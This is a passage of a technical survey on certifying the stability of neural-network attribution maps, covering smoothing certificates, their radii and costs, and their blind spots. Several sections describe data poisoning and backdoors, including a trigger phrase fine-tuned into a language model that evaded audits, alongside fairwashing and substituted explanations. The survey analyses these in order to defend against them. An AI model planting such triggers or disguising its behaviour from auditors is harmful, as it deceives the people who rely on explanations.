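A second problem is that the whole map is stable only if all the predictions behind it are stable for the same pair. The printed proof for Shapley values takes the largest change over all masks but uses the failure probability of a single mask. A safe version would also measure L on the masked inputs and add up the failure probabilities. Occlusion over 49 patches uses 50 predictions, so if each breaks the limit for 0.1% of pairs, the bound on the map may fail for up to 5% of pairs.

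In the experiments, the measured astuteness averaged above the predicted minimum for all 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and attribution method, often by a wide margin. The theorem's gap may matter little in such cases. But Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby. The results are therefore weak evidence about perturbations too small to see, and no evidence about those an attacker computes, since an attacked image is not drawn from the data.

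### Trust regions

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar et al., 2024) looks for the largest ℓ∞ box around an input within which one fixed explanation can be reused. The explanation must still meet a quality criterion throughout the box, such as agreeing closely enough with the model's outputs. The guarantee holds with high probability because the certifier can only query the model, and a finite number of queries can miss a small region where the explanation fails, unless there are assumptions about how the model behaves between the queried points. The guarantee does not cover whether the attribution method would produce the same explanation at another point in the box.

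### Conformal certificates

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying explanations with conformal prediction, which uses measurements on a calibration set to give a guarantee for a new case. To certify stability, they would compare each calibration input with random neighbours and record how much its attribution map changes relative to the distance between the inputs. With 99 calibration images, the limit is the 95th smallest result. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that all orderings of the 100 images are equally likely, its result is within the limit with probability at least 95%.

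This method works for any network and needs no Lipschitz constant. But the limit covers only the change measured over the sampled neighbours, so an attacker can look for a direction the sample missed. The attacker can also submit an unusual image, which breaks exchangeability. Shakhovska and colleagues extend the method to bounded shifts in the data by reweighting the calibration set, and say the system should abstain for larger shifts.

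Many of their reported stability figures measure how far a model's overall attribution profile drifts from a reference, not how much a single map changes when its input does. On one set of Telegram messages, this drift rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300.

One of their experiments shows how an attacker can exploit the dependence on calibration data. They planted a rare trigger phrase in 20% of the messages in one class, then fine-tuned a language model on the data. Adding the phrase to new messages produced the attacker's chosen label 99% of the time. Neither the prediction certificate nor the audit of attributions revealed the problem, because none of the messages used for checking contained the phrase.

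## How large, how tight and how costly the guarantees are

For full-size photographs, the published radii are smaller than the error from rounding an image to whole intensity levels. Certificates that allow a larger change in every pixel exist only for small images and small networks.

### Radii in image terms

An attacker can spread an ℓ2 perturbation evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, changing each by 1/388 of the radius, or put the whole change into one value. The table gives both extremes in intensity levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

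| Certificate | Radius | Image size | Change per value, spread evenly | Change if only one value moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap, Levine and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.03 | 224 × 224, colour | 0.02 levels | 7.7 levels |
| Pixel labels, Anani and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.10 | 224 × 224, colour | 0.07 levels | 25.5 levels |
| Linear regions, Lee and colleagues (median, stronger penalty) | ℓ2, 0.03 | 28 × 28, grey | 0.27 levels | 7.7 levels |
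| Class activation map, Gu and colleagues (one example) | ℓ∞, 0.0009 | 48 × 48 | 0.23 levels | 0.23 levels |
| Gradient intervals, Wicker and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.025 | 28 × 28 | 6.4 levels | 6.4 levels |

An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it cannot store a change of 0.02 levels. An attacker who has to save the image as such a file can change at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each within an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, and at most 650 within a radius of 0.10.

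Rounding every value in a resized photograph to the nearest level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44. A certificate for the unrounded image with a radius of 0.10 would therefore not cover the rounded copy.

The ℓ∞ change of 8/255 that many attack papers allow can have an ℓ2 norm of 12 at full size, more than 100 times the radius of 0.10. Even for two features that score 0.95 and 0.05, the Gaussian rule would need a σ of about 7 to certify a radius of 12, and that much noise would obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

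Which of two radii is larger can depend on the pixel scale. Levine and colleagues state that their ImageNet radius of 0.03 is on the 0-to-1 scale, but Anani and colleagues do not state their scale. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet networks divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If Anani and colleagues add the noise after that step, their radius of 0.10 is only about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is smaller than Levine and colleagues' radius. Anani and colleagues' code is public, so a user can check which scale they used.

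### Where the slack comes from

A certified radius is usually smaller than the true one, partly because the proof assumes worst-case functions whose scores switch at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. An attacker could reach the certified limit on top-k overlap only if many features had such boundaries, all facing the same way.

Suppose instead that displacing 100 features requires moving the input in 100 perpendicular directions. A perturbation of size 0.03 can then move the input by only 0.003 in each direction, a tenth of what the proof allows for. Using more noisy copies does not reduce this slack.

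More copies reduce the sampling error. The next table shows the certified radius for two features with sampled scores of 0.8 and 0.4, at σ = 0.2 and 95% confidence. The second column gives the number of estimates that must all be accurate at once.

| Noisy copies | Estimates covered | Sampling margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | any number | 0 | 0.109 |
| 100,000 | 150,528 | 0.009 | 0.104 |
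| 8,192 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.100 |
| 8,192 | 150,528 | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 150,528 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 150,528 | 0.279 | none |

In the two rows with 8,192 copies, covering the whole image instead of two features nearly doubles the margin, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the features. This bound is probably pessimistic, since the estimates for neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together.

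Loose constants can weaken a guarantee more than either. Levine and colleagues found their bound significantly tighter than a direct application of the privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues, even after they tuned the privacy bound's free parameter. Much of the difference probably comes from the textbook formula for how much privacy Gaussian noise provides. For averages of 0.6 and 0.3, that formula gives a radius of about 0.11σ, while the exact formula gives 0.38σ.

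### Trapping the true minimum

An attack and a certificate bound the true minimum similarity from above and below only if both apply to the same smoothed map, with the same norm and radius. Attacking the smoothed map directly takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to differentiate the map of each noisy copy at every step. This requires second derivatives and a smooth replacement for ReLU.

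The attack can easily take more computation than the certificate. Wang and Kong attacked each image 20 times, with 200 steps per attack and 300 noisy copies per step, which required 1.2 million maps per image, compared with 100,000 for the certificate. They did not attack ImageNet images, because existing attacks do not scale to that size. Levine and colleagues ran their attacks on CIFAR-10, and Anani and colleagues report none. The ImageNet certificates therefore have no upper limit from a direct attack to compare them with, so how loose they are is unknown.

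Liu and colleagues designed their attack against the plain gradient map and then transferred it to the smoothed map. The overlap that remained is still an upper limit on the true minimum. But smoothing removes many of the abrupt changes that such an attack exploits, so the limit is probably too high, which would make the method look safer than it is.

A weak attack makes a valid certificate look looser than it is, because the attack stops further above the true minimum. If a valid certificate's bound is close to the value the attack reaches, the certificate must be tight, however weak the attack. If the certificate is invalid, a close match is not evidence of tightness.

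In one of Wang and Kong's MNIST results, with a noise radius of 1.0, their formula guarantees an ordinary network a cosine of at least 0.80 for perturbations up to 0.105. Their attacks of that size reduced the cosine to 0.85. The closeness of these values doesn't show that the bound is tight, because the corrected bound guarantees nothing at this size and the true minimum could lie anywhere from −1 to 0.85. The near-match between 0.672 and 0.674 in Liu and colleagues' results is misleading for the same reason.

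An implementer can catch such errors by testing on a function whose worst case is known. Suppose feature A scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and feature B scores 1 on the other. The true radius for their order is the input's distance to the boundary. A correct certifier's radius should approach this distance as the number of copies grows and, at 95% confidence, exceed it in no more than 5% of runs.

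Both limits on top-k overlap need to be read against chance, which is k/n for n features. A simple rescaling sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

(overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

After correction for chance, an overlap of 60% becomes 0.50 if k is a fifth of the features, but 0.59 if k is 2,500 out of 150,528. A guarantee below chance still limits an attacker, who might otherwise push the overlap to zero, but it allows the new map to be no more similar to the original than an unrelated map would be. If k is more than half of the n features, any two top-k sets share at least 2k − n features, so a guarantee is informative only if it exceeds that number.

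Even k/n may be too low a baseline for photographs. Objects tend to appear near the centre, so the maps of two different photographs probably overlap more than they would by chance. A certifier can measure this overlap by comparing maps across images.

### What a certificate costs

The compute needed for a smoothing certificate is the number of noisy copies multiplied by the compute for one base map. The table gives this in forward passes. A gradient map takes the equivalent of about two, because the backward pass takes roughly as much compute as the forward pass when gradients for the weights are not computed. The figures for occlusion and RISE use Anani and colleagues' settings at the input layer, where a 16-pixel window moving 8 pixels at a time has 729 positions. The figure for Integrated Gradients assumes 50 steps along the path.

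| Base map | Passes per map | 50 copies | 100 copies | 8,192 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 | 50 | 100 | 8,192 |
| Gradient | 2 | 100 | 200 | 16,384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 819,200 |
| Occlusion | 730 | 36,500 | 73,000 | 6.0 million |
| RISE | 6,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 49 million |

At 1,000 forward passes per second, a gradient map with 8,192 copies takes 16 seconds. RISE takes 10 minutes with 100 copies and almost 14 hours with 8,192. Liu and colleagues warn that a single certified map can take hours for large images or complex networks. That is plausible for RISE but not for the plain gradient on ordinary hardware.

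These computing requirements also affect how to read Anani and colleagues' comparison of 12 attribution methods. They gave every method 100 noisy copies, so RISE used 3,000 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Giving the gradient 1,000 copies would take only 2,000 passes and might let it certify more pixels.

RISE might also take less compute with fewer masks per copy. The Gaussian proof still holds for a random base map if the certifier draws new masks for every copy. For the same 600,000 passes, a certifier could use 1,000 copies with 600 masks each. Each map would be noisier, so only an experiment could show whether more pixels would pass certification.

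Changing k, the sparsification level or the threshold takes almost no extra computation, because the same noisy maps can be reused as long as the confidence level is adjusted for the extra tests. Only a new σ requires new passes.

Few papers report run times. Wang and Kong report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image with ResNet-50, and their default is 100,000 copies. By a rough calculation, 100,000 plain gradients would take about 45 seconds on their graphics card at its peak single-precision speed, and Integrated Gradients usually needs many gradients per copy. The ImageNet runs probably used far fewer copies, so timing a small batch first would give a more reliable estimate for a large study.

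Methods that use the network's weights have different costs:

- **Gradient intervals** take about as long as four forward passes for each radius, with no sampling. The real expense is training a network for which the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.
- **Bounds on class activation maps** took Gu and colleagues about a minute each, for a small network and 48 × 48 images.
- **A full Hessian** for an ImageNet image requires 150,528 products of the Hessian with a vector. At about four forward passes each, this costs as much as RISE with 100 copies. Estimating just the largest singular value takes far fewer products.

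### Choosing the noise level

More noise does not always give a larger radius. Suppose two features swap ranks at a flat boundary a distance d from the input. With exact averages, the Gaussian rule certifies a radius of d for every σ, because the gap between the scores shrinks as the noise grows.

With a finite sample, σ matters. If the sampling margin is 0.031, the best σ is close to d and the certified radius is 88% of d. Halving or doubling σ still gives at least 80% of d. With this margin, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9σ, whatever the scores, so a σ much smaller than d cannot give a radius close to d.

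Real gradient maps often change at many boundaries very close to the input, and averaging over these boundaries may require noise much larger than the target radius. Levine and colleagues' ImageNet tests included a noise level of σ = 0.2, more than six times their radius of 0.03.

For pixel labels, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), so raising the threshold τ allows the same radius with less noise σ. A radius of 0.10 requires σ = 0.15 at τ = 0.75, but only σ = 0.078 at τ = 0.9. The higher threshold keeps the noisy copies closer to the original image but requires at least 169 of them. With exactly 169, a pixel must have the same label in every copy.

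Larger noise changes the map as well as the guarantee. On the 0-to-1 scale, σ = 0.15 typically moves each colour value by 38 levels, and σ = 0.33, used for the largest radius in Anani and colleagues' tests, moves it by 83. At every noise level, certification abstained on almost all of the top pixels from Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, while the certified maps from RISE, occlusion and the activation methods remained clear.

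A clear map can still highlight the wrong place. As the noise grew, the final-layer localization scores of all activation methods except CAM and Grad-CAM fell below chance. Raising τ from 0.60 to 0.75 improved localization for nearly every method, so Anani and colleagues chose 0.75 as their default.

Wang and Kong found little effect of smoothing on a similar localization score. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, the score was 0.402 for Integrated Gradients, 0.409 with uniform noise and 0.411 with Gaussian noise. Their side-by-side pictures are harder to interpret because they compare unequal amounts of noise. They pair Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 with uniform noise from a ball of radius 0.35, which in a 224 × 224 colour image has a standard deviation of only 0.0009 per value, less than a quarter of an intensity level.

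Before accepting a noise level σ, a certifier should check what share of the noisy copies keep the original label and how closely the smoothed map resembles the base map. If either is low, the certificate may apply to a map that no longer explains the prediction the user cares about.

### Choosing the number of copies

The number of copies should follow from the score gaps that the certificate needs to resolve. For a margin c at confidence p, the overlap certificate needs

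q = ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2c²

copies, and it cannot separate two features whose scores differ by less than 2c. For a full-size image at 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes about 3,100 copies and a margin of 0.01 takes about 78,000. A pilot run can show how large the gaps are. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, going from 8,192 to 100,000 copies costs 12 times as much and enlarges the radius by only 14%.

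The simplest safe procedure is to choose the noise level σ on a few images set aside, then certify the remaining images with fresh noise. A certifier who instead tries five noise levels on the same image and keeps the best result has five chances of error. Running each at 99% confidence restores 95% confidence overall and raises the margin only from 0.031 to 0.032. The certifier must then show the user the map for the chosen σ, because each noise level defines a different smoothed map.

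### The methods side by side

The table uses corrected results where a published proof or formula fails. "None" in the sixth column means the method does not sample. The radii are those the authors tested or reported, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Method | What it certifies | Measure | Norm and radius | Largest dataset | Samples | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsified SmoothGrad, Levine and colleagues | smoothed, sparsified gradient map | top-k overlap | ℓ2, 0.03 | ImageNet | 8,192 | scores between 0 and 1 |
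| Rényi-Robust-Smooth, Liu and colleagues | smoothed map of votes by rank | top-k overlap | ℓ1 and ℓ2 after corrections; the ℓ∞ claim at 0.03 fails | VOC2007 | 50 | fixed class |
| Pixel labels, Anani and colleagues | smoothed, sparsified map from any method | majority class of each pixel | ℓ2, 0.10 to 0.22 | ImageNet | 100 | none about the network |
| Uniform smoothing, Wang and Kong | smoothed Integrated Gradients map | cosine | ℓ2, below 0.012 on ImageNet at the largest noise radius in their main tests | ImageNet | 100,000 by default | proven limit on the length of every base map |
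| Removal-based bounds, Lin and colleagues | base map from SHAP, occlusion or RISE | ℓ2 distance | ℓ2, any size, but vacuous for large ones | four-feature synthetic data | none | known Lipschitz constant |
| Linear regions, Lee and colleagues | base gradient map | no change at all | ℓ2, median 0.03 | MNIST | none | ReLU network |
| Gradient intervals, Wicker and colleagues | base gradient map | range of each score | ℓ∞, 0.025 | medical images with up to 2,352 values | none | supported layers; special training for useful bounds |
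| Class activation bounds, Gu and colleagues | base class activation map | top-k set | ℓ∞, 0.0009 in one example | 48 × 48 traffic signs | none | small convolutional network |
| Multiplicative smoothing, Xue and colleagues | prediction from a feature mask | predicted class | at most 4 revealed patches at λ = 1/8 | ImageNet | 64 masks | smoothed classifier; unchanged pixel values |

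## What the guarantees leave out

Most of the certificates discussed so far cover only changes to the input, with the model and the explanation procedure fixed. They no longer apply once someone replaces the model or the procedure. Anani and colleagues name model manipulation, backdoors and data poisoning as other ways to attack an explanation, but limit their work to small input changes. The 2026 verification method of Wang and colleagues also assumes a fixed network.

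### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose x₁ records a loan applicant's sex and x₂ records membership of a pension scheme that admits only one sex, so x₁ = x₂ for every real applicant. One model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. Both models give the same output for every real applicant, but their gradient maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Each model's attribution map is constant across inputs, so both maps have a certificate at every radius. Smoothing a constant map leaves it unchanged. The gradient intervals also have zero width in a box of any size. If an auditor means to examine the first model but receives the second model's map and certificate, the certificate is valid and the map shows no reliance on sex. Comparing the two models' outputs on real applicants would not reveal the switch either.

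An auditor who can send made-up inputs to the deployed model could tell the two apart with a single query in which x₁ and x₂ differ. But the model's outputs on made-up inputs may not represent its behaviour on real ones. Smoothing has the same weakness, because almost every noisy copy violates x₁ = x₂. A smoothed map therefore depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in practice, and tests on real data don't check that behaviour.

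### Altered models

People can exploit this freedom deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered image classifiers to produce misleading maps across the whole ImageNet validation set, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that classifiers that decide purely by race or gender can have harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that if real data fill only a low-dimensional part of the input space, then for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all real data and almost any chosen gradient map.

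A misleading map could be easier to certify than a faithful one. If an altered model gives nearly the same map for every image, that map will probably change little under small perturbations. No one seems to have tested this.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, report that networks can still give misleading Grad-CAM maps without losing accuracy, and they propose a partial defence. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, but Grad-CAM explains a single score, which can change without affecting the probabilities. DiffGradCAM instead explains a difference between scores. In the version they recommend for ImageNet, this is the chosen class's score minus the mean of the others. DiffGradCAM takes about 50 milliseconds per map, the same as Grad-CAM.

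They say the defence works because inflating a single class score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, but that is true only if all the scores rise by the same amount. The defence also does nothing for the two linear models, because each has only one score and there is nothing to subtract.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) check explanations against real data. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) Their method, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and tries to predict the model's output from those features alone, using the most similar cases in the dataset. A good explanation should allow accurate predictions. The researchers report that AXE detected manipulated explanations with a 100% success rate.

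That result doesn't extend to features that carry the same information. In the loan example, x₁ and x₂ predict either model's output equally well, so AXE would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score for both models. Two of Rawal and colleagues' principles also conflict in this example. Explanations should differ when models work differently inside, but they should not depend on behaviour outside the real data. The two linear models work differently inside but behave differently only outside the real data, so no pair of maps can satisfy both.

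Two other papers describe limits on detection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that several detection strategies exist but cannot eliminate cherry-picking in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a result that detecting one form of manipulation is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely.

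### Limiting what a changed model can do

Wicker and colleagues' weight intervals and Lin and colleagues' bound allow only small changes to the model. Turning the model x₁ into the model x₂ requires a 100% change in one weight and a new connection for the other feature, which is far outside the intervals.

Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the real data. In the loan example, the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Projecting either (1, 0) or (0, 1) onto that line gives (0.5, 0.5), so switching the models no longer changes the map. But an auditor may want to know which of the two features the model uses, and the projected map does not show that.

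For images, the certifier has to estimate the directions in which real data vary. Anders and colleagues needed about 48 hours on four graphics processors to do this for CIFAR-10, and they call it computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. Someone who knows that the map is projected onto these directions can also try to manipulate the projected map directly. Anders and colleagues found this considerably harder in their tests, but they did not prove it impossible.

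For tabular data, an option that takes less work is to report one total score for each group of features that carry the same information. Both linear models give the group {x₁, x₂} a total of 1. The scores must be added with their signs, because the model 6x₁ − 5x₂ also has the same outputs on real applicants, and its scores total 1 with signs but 11 if their absolute values are added.

### Poisoned data and substituted explanations

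Someone who deploys a model honestly may still end up with a manipulated one. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort attacks by whether they change the input, the training data, the model or the explanation procedure. Poisoned training data produce a different model, and a certifier who starts from the finished model cannot detect the change.

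A backdoor can make a stable attribution map misleading. A trigger added to the input changes the prediction but leaves the map as it was for the clean input, so a user who compares the two maps sees no sign of the attack. A certificate for the clean input does not help, because adding a visible trigger usually moves the input far outside the certified radius.

Some explanation methods also depend on reference data. For a linear model with independent replacement values, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average in the reference data. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and income has a weight of 0.1 per thousand. The score for income is −2 if the average income in the reference data is 50,000, but zero if the average is 30,000. The bound for removal-based methods holds in both cases, so it does not show whether the reference data were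 a fair choice.

A provider can also replace the explanation outright. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies explanation models that agree with an unfair model on most cases but look fairer. The share of cases on which they agree is called fidelity, and high fidelity can be misleading. With 1,000 applicants and a fidelity of 95%, the two models disagree about 50 people. All 50 could be women whom the real model rejects and the explanation model accepts.

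### Proving that the computation was correct

Cryptography can prevent some of these substitutions. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that keeps its model secret but has to explain its decisions to customers. The bank could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or choose explanation settings that make a biased decision look harmless. Their system works in two stages:

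1. Before any customer applies, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The explanation settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer can check from the proof that the bank ran the stated procedure on the committed weights, and learns nothing else about the weights.

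LIME relies on random samples, so a dishonest bank might keep drawing until it found a favourable set. The system prevents this by generating the samples from two random numbers, one that the bank fixes in advance and one that the customer sends. Smoothing certificates would benefit from the same precaution, because a provider could otherwise report only the best of several runs.

In tests by Yadav and colleagues, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and it was about 13 kilobytes long. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, with 14 to 23 input features, and LIME used 300 samples. By a rough count, a gradient map on ResNet-50 with 8,192 noisy copies takes several hundred million times as many multiplications, so proofs for smoothing certificates on full-size images look infeasible with this system.

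The proof ties the explanation to a model but does not show that the model is trustworthy. In the loan example, a bank could commit to the model x₂, use it for every decision, and prove correctly that its map is (0, 1). Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent manipulation when the model is corrupt, and they suggest cryptographic proofs of training as a remedy. Such a proof could show that the bank followed a stated training procedure on stated data, but not that the data were free of poison.

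### Input changes outside the ball

Many everyday changes to an image are enormous by the standards of these certificates, whose ℓ2 radii for full-size photographs run from 0.03 to 0.22. On a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1:

| Change | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| Brightening every value by 10 of 255 levels | 15 |
| Moving a black-and-white edge, 100 pixels long, sideways by one pixel | 17 |
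| Turning a 16 × 16 patch from black to white | 28 |

Rotating the image by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels, so the norm can easily be even larger. The change in brightness has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04 and the other two changes have an ℓ∞ norm of 1, all above the 0.025 that Wicker and colleagues certified on small medical images.

Attackers can also use such changes. Baniecki and Biecek describe work on patches that cause misclassification when added to an image, and on physical objects that classifiers get wrong from several viewpoints. Those attacks targeted predictions, but a certificate for a small ball does not protect the attribution map from similar changes.

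Certificates for specific changes are possible in principle. To cover brightness, a certifier could shift all the values in each noisy copy by its own random amount, instead of adding separate noise to each value. The Gaussian proof then applies to the brightness shift, provided no values are cut off at black or white. With a standard deviation of 0.1, two features with average scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would keep their order under any uniform change of up to 14 levels. This guarantee would cover only uniform changes in brightness.

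Rotation is harder to certify. Rotating a pixel image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. The similarity measure also has to change, because a good map should rotate with the image, and that rotation would count as instability in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

Even a change of units can alter an attribution map. Heo and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding a constant to the input changed the results of several attribution methods. Suppose a model adds two temperatures, 1 °C and 3 °C. Input × Gradient gives them 25% and 75% of the attribution. If the model instead receives them in kelvins and subtracts 546.3 from their sum, its output stays the same, but Input × Gradient now gives each temperature about 50%. The plain gradient is (1, 1) in both cases.

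### Stable maps and correct maps

A procedure that returns the same map for every input and every model has a perfect certificate but explains nothing. The nearly constant grid patterns that Anani and colleagues certified come close to this. A correct map sometimes has to change when the input does. In the toy model from the first section, the gradient switches from one feature to the other at a distance of 0.007, so a procedure whose map provably stays the same up to a distance of 0.1 cannot be reporting the gradient. Rawal and colleagues likewise argue that a quality measure should not always favour an explanation that stays the same when the input changes.

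A simple test is to replace the model's weights with random ones and recompute the map. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. Heo and colleagues note that some popular methods failed this test because their maps were too stable. Grad-CAM passed, but the models that Heo and colleagues altered still produced misleading Grad-CAM maps. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but not a model built to mislead.

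### Questions for an auditor

Someone who relies on a certified map in an audit needs answers that the certificate cannot supply:

1. **Is this the model that makes the decisions?** A commitment to the weights from before the audit is good evidence, if the auditor can check live decisions against it.
2. **Where did the training data come from?** Ask who could have added to or changed them, and whether anyone has searched for hidden triggers.
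3. **Do outcomes differ between groups?** In the loan example, comparing decisions for men and women reveals the problem with either model, whatever the map shows.
4. **Which features carry the same information?** A low score for a sensitive feature means little if another feature can stand in for it.
5. **Can the auditor rerun the explanation?** This requires the software version, the settings, the reference data and random numbers that the provider did not choose alone.
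6. **Does the map respond when it should?** Compare it with the maps for unrelated inputs and for a model with random weights.
7. **How will inputs vary in use?** If cameras, lighting or file compression can move an image further than the certified radius, the auditor needs separate tests for those changes.
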